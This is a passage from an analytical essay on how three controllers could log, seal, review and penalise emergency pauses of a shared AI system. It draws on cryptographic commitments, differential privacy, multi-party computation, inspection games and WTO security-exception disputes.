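The length of the commitment reveals nothing, but the size of an encrypted copy filed for timed disclosure normally increases with the size of the text. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows how revealing size can be, describing an attack that infers the topic of a question to an AI model from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carry the answer.

An informant's message might be 2 KB and a set of server records 2 MB, so B could tell them apart by size even when they are encrypted. A can prevent this by padding every encrypted reason to the same size, say 4 MB. Five overrides a year would then take only 20 MB. The entry should also have a fixed number of places for evidence hashes, with random values in the unused ones, so that B can't count the files.

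Making sealed entries the same size does not hide when they were made. *A Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption Approach to Confidential Federated Kaplan Meier Survival Analysis* (2024) describes a system in which several sites compute a joint statistic from encrypted data. Every site sends the same number of blocks, so the number reveals nothing about any one site. But the paper notes that the upload times may show the order in which the sites took part, and that the encryption does not protect against this.

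The category is more sensitive than the length, since B can infer from "theft of the weights" that somebody is under suspicion. A broader label such as "security" reveals less, but makes it harder for B and C to check whether A later changes its reason. A can instead prove that the category is one of the eight without revealing which, and open that field later.

Broad labels also protect less when B can combine them. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives an example with two tables of credit scores. Each table shows only a partial postcode and an age range, so each description fits four people. Someone who knows that Marcia appears in both tables can look for a score that occurs in both of her groups of four. Only 613 does, so it must be hers. Similarly, "security", "night shift" and "person at risk" may each fit dozens of B's staff, but all three together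 may fit only two or three.

The length of a pause can reveal the urgency of the case and the kind of evidence behind it. If a rule ties the length to the evidence, B could infer from a 24-hour pause that A has an enrolled source. To avoid this, the controllers should accept at least two kinds of evidence for each length.

The choice of reviewer can also be a clue. A random draw reveals nothing, but if the same reviewer handles every override about an employee, B can infer from a repeated name that the cases are connected. The panel could sign its verdicts jointly so that B does not see who read the reason, but B and C would then find it harder to notice a reviewer who approves everything.

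#### Delays and dummy entries

A can publish some details later or in batches, but not the commitment itself. For example, the reviewer's first verdict could always appear exactly 24 hours after the pause, even if the reviewer decided within two hours. B would then learn nothing from the speed of the decision, but would wait longer for reassurance.

Batches hide which detail belongs to which override if each batch covers more than one override. Frankle and colleagues designed their system for courts, and Hicks and colleagues designed theirs for requests for personal data, both of which involve far more cases than an override log. Hicks and colleagues cite about 750,000 requests a year for communications data in Britain, or one every nine seconds of working time. Even at that rate, they warn that large batches delay urgent requests, and they suggest sending out incomplete batches after a time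 limit.

If the controllers together make four overrides a year at random times, a given override has another one for company in only some of the batches:

| Details published | Chance that another override is in the same batch |
|---|---|
| Monthly | 28% |
| Every three months | 63% |
| Yearly | 98% |

A yearly batch gives reasonable cover, but it comes after the 180-day opening, so it suits only the fields that stay closed after that date.

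Dummy entries, made to look like real ones, can hide the entries that follow a pause, such as new evidence or a message to the reviewer. They cannot imitate the pause itself, since B would notice that nothing had stopped. Every controller could file a 64 KB encrypted entry at noon each day. Almost all would be blank, and any real material would go into the next day's entry. This would take up about 23 MB a year per controller and hide both the time and the number of A's later filings.

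To stop A from storing alternative reasons in dummy entries, the rule should require A to open every dummy after a set period, or to prove in zero knowledge that the entry either is blank or adds to an override already in the log.

### Why cover for hundreds of judges fails among three controllers

Group signatures let anyone check that a member of a group signed something without learning which member, though a manager can usually identify the signer if there is a dispute. Ring signatures work similarly but have no such manager. Frankle and colleagues suggest both for judges in areas with little crime, where a criminal organisation might change its behaviour if it learned that a particular judge had approved surveillance. If any of about 900 federal judges could have signed, the signature reveals very little.

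If three controllers share a group signature, B knows that it did not sign, so the signer is A or C. If C tells B that it did not sign either, B knows that the signer is A. Hiding the signer would also make it harder to stop A from overusing the power. Group signatures are more useful inside A, where they can conceal which of 50 officers approved the pause.

Hicks and colleagues calculate the protection in their log from the number of possible pairs of agency and company. With 40 agencies and 50 companies, an outsider guessing which agency asked which company for data has a one in 2,000 chance of being right. In an override log that hid who acted and whose staff were under suspicion, B would have four pairs to consider: A acting against B or C, and C acting against A or B. Once B and C shared what they knew, two pairs would remain, and a suspicious transfer at 01:54 would point to one of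 those pairs.

Proofs that refer to one of many entries have the same weakness. They can hide which of hundreds of court orders a request relied on. But if A has paused the system only twice before, a proof that the new suspect also appears in one of A's earlier reasons leaves B with just two candidate entries.

That link can expose the source. Suppose B works out which earlier pause concerned the same suspect and assumes that the same person reported both times. If nine of the 200 staff were logged in on each night and shifts were random, there is a 72% chance that the source is the only person who was logged in on both nights. Real teams often work the same nights, so more people would have been logged in on both. A should give such a proof only if the override rule requires it, and preferably to the reviewer alone.

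### Computing a total without showing the figures

The controllers may want to know how often overrides rest on human sources without revealing how many of their own did. Multi-party computation lets them compute this together from their secret inputs. Each controller learns only the result and whatever it can deduce from the result and its own input.

Suppose that A has made two such pauses this year, B one and C none. Each splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to the figure when only the last two digits count. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the others:

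| Owner of the figure | Number held by A | Number held by B | Number held by C | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 80 | 81 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 55 | 33 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 9 | 21 | 0 |
| Column total | 24 | 44 | 35 | 3 |

Each controller publishes only its column total. The three totals add up to 103, and the last two digits, 03, give the answer, 3. B has seen one of A's three numbers, 80, which is random, so B can't infer A's figure from it.

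Frankle and colleagues tested several versions of this for American judges. In the simplest, each judge sends one masked figure to a facilitator, who adds up the figures, and an analyst then removes the masks. This version summed figures from 400 parties in just under 75 seconds, but the individual figures stay secret only if the facilitator and the analyst do not collude.

A more general version, in which all judges took part equally, took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges because the work grows with the square of their number. Frankle and colleagues therefore designed a hierarchical version, in which each judge splits a figure into twelve shares and sends one to each of the twelve regional appeals courts, whose servers do the remaining computation. The judges can then go offline, and their figures stay secret if at least one server is honest. This version handled 1,000 judges in less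 than 20 seconds, not counting the time to collect the shares. Counting how many judges exceeded a limit, such as ten orders for data from Google, took much longer.

These tests ran on a single computer with randomly generated figures, but three controllers adding three small numbers need far less speed. A bigger concern is that A might enter zero to hide that it has informants, so it should attach a zero-knowledge proof that its figure matches its sealed reasons.

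### What a total reveals in a small group

The computation hides the inputs, but the total can reveal them. B subtracts its own 1 from the total of 3 and learns that A's and C's figures add up to 2. If B and C share their figures, they can work out that A's is 2.

Statistical offices face the same difficulty when they publish business figures. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data* describes a region with two mining companies, where each can subtract its own turnover from the published total to find the other's. Offices therefore usually require at least three contributors. The minimum has to be higher if contributors might pool their figures, and is at least four if two of them might do so. Ritchie, in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, notes that many organisations require five, ten or twenty, and calls these higher limits entirely subjective. Three controllers meet only the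 lowest minimum, and B and C have good reason to pool their figures.

Repeated totals reveal even more. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* gives the example of a company with 25 employees whose average salary rises from $500,000 to $505,000 when it hires Rick. Anyone who sees both averages can calculate that Rick earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. Similarly, if the controllers publish a running total of pauses that rested on a human source, and it rises from 3 in January to 4 in July when the only pause in between was A's, B knows that A's pause rested on a human source. Frankle and colleagues warn against publishing statistics too often because observers could match them with the dates of particular orders.

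### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise to the published figure. Changing one record, here whether one pause was based on a human source, can then change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so if B thought there was a 50% chance that A's latest pause was based on a source, the published figure could raise that to at most 73%, even if B and C had pooled their figures.

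The usual method for a count is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which is symmetrical around zero and makes larger values less likely. *Differential privacy for counting queries* (Naldi and D'Acquisto, 2014) gives the standard deviation as √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1, which is too much for a count of two or three. At that setting, if the true count is 3 and the controllers round the result, they publish the correct figure only 39% of the time and are off by two or more 22% of the time. If the true count is zero, the unrounded result is negative half the time. Rounding makes the figure easier to read without weakening the protection, as *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) points out.

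Naldi and D'Acquisto also show that someone who knows the size of the database and the expected share of positive answers can get a more accurate estimate of the true count than the noisy figure. B knows part of this because it saw how many times the system stopped. If the system stopped four times and the published figure is 6, B knows the true count is at most 4. The 73% limit still holds, but B starts from a better guess than an outsider would.

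The privacy loss also adds up. If the controllers publish five running totals that all include A's pause, each at ε = 1, the combined ε is 5 and B's estimate could rise from 50% to 99.3%. A single total can also reveal more about a source who prompted several pauses. If a source prompted three, ε is effectively 3 for the question of whether that source exists, and the estimate could reach 95%. NIST quotes a scientist behind its 2025 guidelines as saying that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. With only three controllers, more noise would mean readers could learn almost nothing from a yearly count.

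The controllers should also generate the noise inside the joint computation, where none of them sees its value. Anyone who knows the value can subtract it, and Hicks and colleagues warn that an analyst who sets the noise can distort the statistics by accident or on purpose.

A total over several years is more useful, because the noise stays the same size while the count grows. Suppose the controllers make 20 overrides in five years, 12 of them based on human sources. At ε = 1, the noise is smaller than 3 in 95% of cases, so the published figure will usually lie between 9 and 15. Readers can tell that informants play a large part, but not whether most of the overrides relied on them. In a single year with four overrides, the same noise could turn a count of 2 into anything from −1 to 5.

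The log already shows many other useful statistics, so these need neither noise nor joint computation. B and C can count exactly how often each controller paused the system, how many hours the pauses lasted, how many reasons the reviewers rejected and how many openings came late. The controllers should publish noisy totals only for the few figures that B and C cannot get from the visible entries, such as how many reports of theft proved correct. They should publish each total once, after about five years, because every further figure about the same pauses helps B infer what is sealed.

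## When the reason is withheld, false or disputed

A failure in the log doesn't always mean that A abused its power. A's officers may have lost the random value, or its source may have mistaken a backup for a theft. The override rule should therefore separate failures that anyone can demonstrate from those that require judgment, and state the consequences of each.

### What each failure proves

| Failure | What the records prove | What remains uncertain |
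|---|---|---|
| No entry | The servers obeyed a pause command signed with A's key, and the log has no entry for it | Whether A hid the override or the log was down |
| Opening does not match | The text A disclosed is not the text A sealed | Whether A rewrote the reason or sent the wrong file |
| Invalid proof | A has not shown that the reason meets the rule | Whether the reason meets it anyway |
| Missed deadline | The due date passed without an opening or an extension | Whether A refused, forgot or lost the random value |
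| Negative verdict | The reviewer signed a rejection of this override | Whether the reviewer was right |
| Honest mistake | A had sealed this report when it acted | Whether A believed the report, and whether it should have |

Any controller can use signed records to show a missing entry, a mismatch, an invalid proof or a missed deadline, and an outside arbitrator who repeats the check will get the same result. Assessing a negative verdict or a mistaken reason requires judgement.

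A must also file its opening in the log, or the demonstrable failures can no longer be proved. If A sent the opening by email, B could change a comma in it and accuse A of a mismatch, or deny that the message arrived. A should sign the opening and encrypt it so that only B and C can read it.

An invalid proof is weak evidence of abuse, because A's software may have used an old version of the rule. A should be able to replace the proof at any time within the hour allowed for filing it.

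Honest mistakes are the hardest to handle fairly. Suppose the employee was making an authorised backup that A's source misunderstood. B has lost three days of work, even though the opening matches the commitment and every proof is valid. The reviewer should judge A by what it knew at 02:14, because a controller that expects punishment for every false alarm will wait for certainty while the copying continues. A would still be at fault if it had ignored an earlier report that the source was unreliable.

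A single wrong report is weak evidence of dishonesty, since errors are common even where staff must document every fact, as the audits of FBI surveillance applications found. Several wrong reports in a row are stronger evidence. If honest reports are right 70% of the time, five in a row would all be wrong by chance only about once in 400 times.

### Who may extend the secrecy

The reason should open on day 180 unless someone other than A decides otherwise. A would apply to the reviewer by day 150 and show four things:

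- which fields need to stay closed;
- whom or what their disclosure would harm;
- why that danger still exists;
- why opening the other fields would not be enough.

Embarrassment should not count as harm, and a reason should not qualify for an extension unless a reviewer has approved it. Otherwise A could invent a source and then ask for an extension to protect it.

The reviewer who approved the reason can decide on an extension without exposing the reason to another reader, but may want to hide a bad verdict. A sensible compromise is to let that reviewer grant one extension of up to 180 days and to send any later application to someone else. B and C should be able to argue for disclosure even though they cannot see the reason. B might point out that it has suspended the employee for six months over an accusation that nobody can answer.

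A reviewer's illness should not expose a source. An application filed on time could therefore trigger one automatic 14-day delay, which A could not repeat.

If A asks for an extension to keep the written account closed, B may conclude that the source still works there. The controllers can avoid this by keeping the identifying fields of every reason closed for longer, such as three years. A would then seldom need an extension, and B would learn nothing from seeing those fields closed on day 180.

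### When silence counts against A

If A has no extension and still refuses to open, B and C may want to treat the silence as a sign of guilt, which lawyers call an adverse inference. Economists have worked out when this inference is justified.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may withhold the number but cannot lie about it. If a box is labeled as having at least six apples, buyers conclude that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If there is no label, they assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misstate them.

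A controller with excellent evidence would open its sealed reason to distinguish itself from the rest. The controller with the next best evidence would then do the same, and so on until only those with invented reasons stayed silent. This process is called unravelling, and it could apply to A, which cannot change its sealed reason.

The argument assumes that disclosure is free and that the other side knows there is something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in the model can in effect check the claim "I have reported everything I know". *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) describes two older explanations for silence that drop these assumptions. In one, disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors learn from it. In the other, some people have no information and cannot prove it, so others can pretend to have none. A might stay silent for either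 kind of reason, because opening could endanger its source or because A could claim to have lost the random value.

Bertomeu and colleagues combine both explanations in a model where only the person deciding whether to disclose knows the cost of disclosing. In the model, costs can give an honest party a reason to stay silent, though they do not always prevent full disclosure. The cost may also depend on the information. This matters for A because the person closest to the thief often has the best evidence and is also the easiest source to identify.

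Suppose 20% of pauses are abuses and a controller that abused its power never opens its reason. The meaning of silence then depends on how often honest controllers stay silent too:

| Honest controllers who stay silent | Chance that a silent controller abused its power |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 22% |

In the last case, B and C learn almost nothing from silence, since they already put the chance of abuse at 20%. They can learn much more by offering A the safer option of showing the reason to an independent reviewer. If only 2% of honest controllers would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of abuse to 93%. The rule should therefore allow an adverse inference when A refuses a reviewer, but not when A keeps a field closed under a valid extension.

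International judges have been cautious about such inferences. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1949) asked Britain for naval orders about the passage of its warships off Albania. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that the events did not support.

Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia shows the risk of a court being cautious about withheld evidence. In its 2007 judgment, the International Court of Justice cleared Serbia of committing genocide, though not of failing to prevent it, without demanding unedited records of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council. Judge Al-Khasawneh dissented, arguing that the court should have required the full records or, failing that, drawn inferences more freely. IWPR's *How Belgrade Escaped Genocide Charge* quotes sources who said Serbia had used national security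 to stop another tribunal from passing the records on. It adds that many people believed the records contained evidence of Belgrade's direct involvement in the wars.

### How likely detection must be

B and C do not need to catch every abuse if the penalty is large enough. Game theorists study this through inspection games, in which one player may secretly break a rule and the other has limited means of checking. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces these games to work by Dresher and Kuhn on arms reduction treaties.

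Let *g* be what A gains from an unjustified override that nobody detects, *L* what A loses if somebody does, and *p* the probability of detection. On average A gets

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*,

so abuse does not pay when *p* is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*). If *g* = 1 and *L* = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. At 10% detection A would still gain 0.5 on average, and at 30% it would lose 0.5. The threshold rises with the prize. If a three-day pause let A beat B to a contract worth 20, detection would have to reach 83%.

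Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. In the main example, which uses illustrative values, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, secretly breaking it is worth 3.2 if the other does not find out in time, and getting caught leaves 1.0. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating successfully and loses 1.5 if caught, so the chance of catching it in time must be above about 32% to deter it. A country that cheats at this threshold still succeeds about 68% of the time, so B and C should aim well above the minimum if A may miscalculate or stop caring about the penalty.

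Gan also requires that monitoring cost each country no more than the country gains from cooperation. That cost covers only resources, but for A, every review also risks leaking the source's name.

The controllers could limit this risk by reviewing only some overrides, but A should not be able to predict which. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises a game by Dresher in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods and the other player can count them. If the controllers paid for four reviews a year and used the last one in September, A could invent reasons freely for the rest of the year. The controllers can avoid this by holding a public random draw after each override to decide whether to review it.

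#### The cost of wrongful findings

Raising *L* may deter abuse, but it can also deter justified overrides, because reviewers sometimes reject genuine reasons. If they do so with probability *q*, A loses an average of *qL* on a justified override and will act only if its own benefit is larger than that.

The reviewer assumed earlier catches 80% of invented reasons and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine ones. With *L* = 4, A loses 0.4 on average when it makes a justified pause. Suppose the three controllers share the benefit of the pause equally, and it totals 0.9 after subtracting the lost work. A's share is only 0.3, so it does not pause, and all three miss the benefit. If the controllers raised *L* to 20, A's average loss would be 2, and it would pause only in the most serious emergencies.

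Adding a second reviewer helps more than increasing the penalty. Suppose A loses *L* only if a second reviewer, working independently, also rejects the reason. The controllers would still catch 64% of invented reasons, far above the 20% threshold, but would punish only 1% of honest overrides. A's average loss would fall to 0.04. The second reviewer would read a genuine reason only if the first had rejected it, so the risk of a leak would rise only from 5% to about 5.5%.

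*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) studies the same tradeoff in alliances, where the voting rule determines how often members retaliate correctly or by mistake. Letting either reviewer condemn A alone would catch 96% of invented reasons but punish 19% of honest overrides. These figures assume the reviewers' errors are independent, so they are too favourable if both reviewers rely on the same false evidence.

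### Which penalties work

A can lose its right to act alone, say for a year. A could still pause the system with C's vote, as for any ordinary change, but would have to wait for C and perhaps tell C about the source. This penalty suits a confirmed negative verdict because it removes the power that A misused. It does little to deter A if A expects no emergencies. If A values a year of the right at only 0.5, the detection threshold rises to 67%. B and C also lose protection, since A may be the only controller with an informant close to the next thief.

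Automatic expiry reduces what A can gain. Suppose the pause ends after six hours unless A files a valid proof, and the benefit of an unjustified pause grows in proportion to its length. A then gains a twelfth as much from an abuse without a proof, which lowers the threshold from 20% to about 2%. The servers can enforce the expiry without a ruling on whether A is guilty. But a real thief could resume copying if a software fault made an honest A's proof invalid, so B should have to change the relevant passwords before the system restarts.

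A deposit works well for missed deadlines. Each controller would pay money to an outside holder in advance, and A would forfeit 1% of its deposit for each day an opening was late. The money should not go to B and C, who would otherwise profit from disputing A's overrides. But a rich state might treat the deposit as the price of a pause, so repeated forfeits should also lead to suspension.

The most severe response is to end the arrangement or expel A from it. A will take that threat seriously only if B and C would be better off carrying it out. In Gan's example, a country that discovers a breach gets a payoff of 1.0 if it resumes development and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to resume is believable. If A supplies half the computing power, B and C might lose more by expelling A than by tolerating a few invented emergencies. They should reserve this threat for repeated abuse or a false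 entry that hid lasting damage.

A should not face any of these penalties for an honest mistake, but A could compensate B and C for part of their lost work. The payment should be small because, like a wrongful finding, it discourages justified pauses.

### Unexplained security claims in trade law

States have long disagreed about who may judge an emergency that one of them declares. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a World Trade Organization member break its trade obligations when it considers this necessary to protect its essential security interests, including during war or another "emergency in international relations".

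The WTO first ruled on this exception in the panel report *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). From 2014, Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Kazakhstan and other countries. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked the exception but explained very little. It referred to a publicly known emergency that had begun in 2014. Later it described the situation as a hypothetical and pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own reports, which mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the conflict in the east.

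The panel decided that it could review the claim, but left some questions largely to Russia:

| Question | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an emergency? | The panel | Yes, the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict |
| Which security interests were at stake? | Russia, in good faith | Russia's account was "minimally satisfactory" |
| Could the restrictions plausibly protect them? | The panel | Yes, they were not too remote from the emergency |
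| Were the restrictions necessary? | Russia | The panel did not review this |

The WTO panel found that good faith required Russia to describe its interests well enough "to demonstrate their veracity", and that a state must give more detail the further its emergency is from armed conflict. Russia won, and WTO members adopted the panel's report three weeks later, according to a case note with the same title.

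The plausibility test may be too easy to pass. *Separating the Political from the Economic* found obvious economic motives for the restrictions and questioned whether Russia had applied them in good faith. The panel's standard is also a poor fit for A's case. Russia could be vague because everyone knew about the conflict. Only A and its source know about the copying, so A would have to give B and C more detail than Russia gave, even though it can safely disclose less. A reviewer who reads the reason in private can apply the good-faith test without A having to reveal those details to B and C.

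The United States rejects even this limited review. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), it asks members to agree that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies, and that a panel may only note that a state has invoked it. It argues that litigation is futile because no state would withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security. That argument is weaker for a 72-hour pause, because the verdict mainly affects whether A may act alone next time.

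Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes the United States as largely alone in its position. Naidu (2026) warns in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* that this position would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy that most developing countries could not use.

In an earlier American proposal, from December 2024, the Biden administration suggested protecting affected states to some extent by having them bring a "non-violation" claim, as *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) recounts. They could then seek to rebalance trade concessions without a ruling on whether the security measure was justified. The override rule could similarly require A to pay B and C a fixed amount for every hour of a pause, whatever the reason, while letting A keep that reason secret.

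The dispute remains unresolved. The WTO's General Council met in October 2026 but did not decide on any of the proposed reforms, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. On 24 November the United States again opposed a proposal to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that 132 members supported the proposal, their 102nd attempt.

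Because the WTO's Appellate Body has no members, a state that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels had rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs. Some WTO members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. If the appeal panel needed A's consent to fill a vacancy, A could block a negative verdict in the same way. The controllers should therefore appoint substitutes before the first override and let the original verdict stand if nobody can hear an appeal within 30 days.
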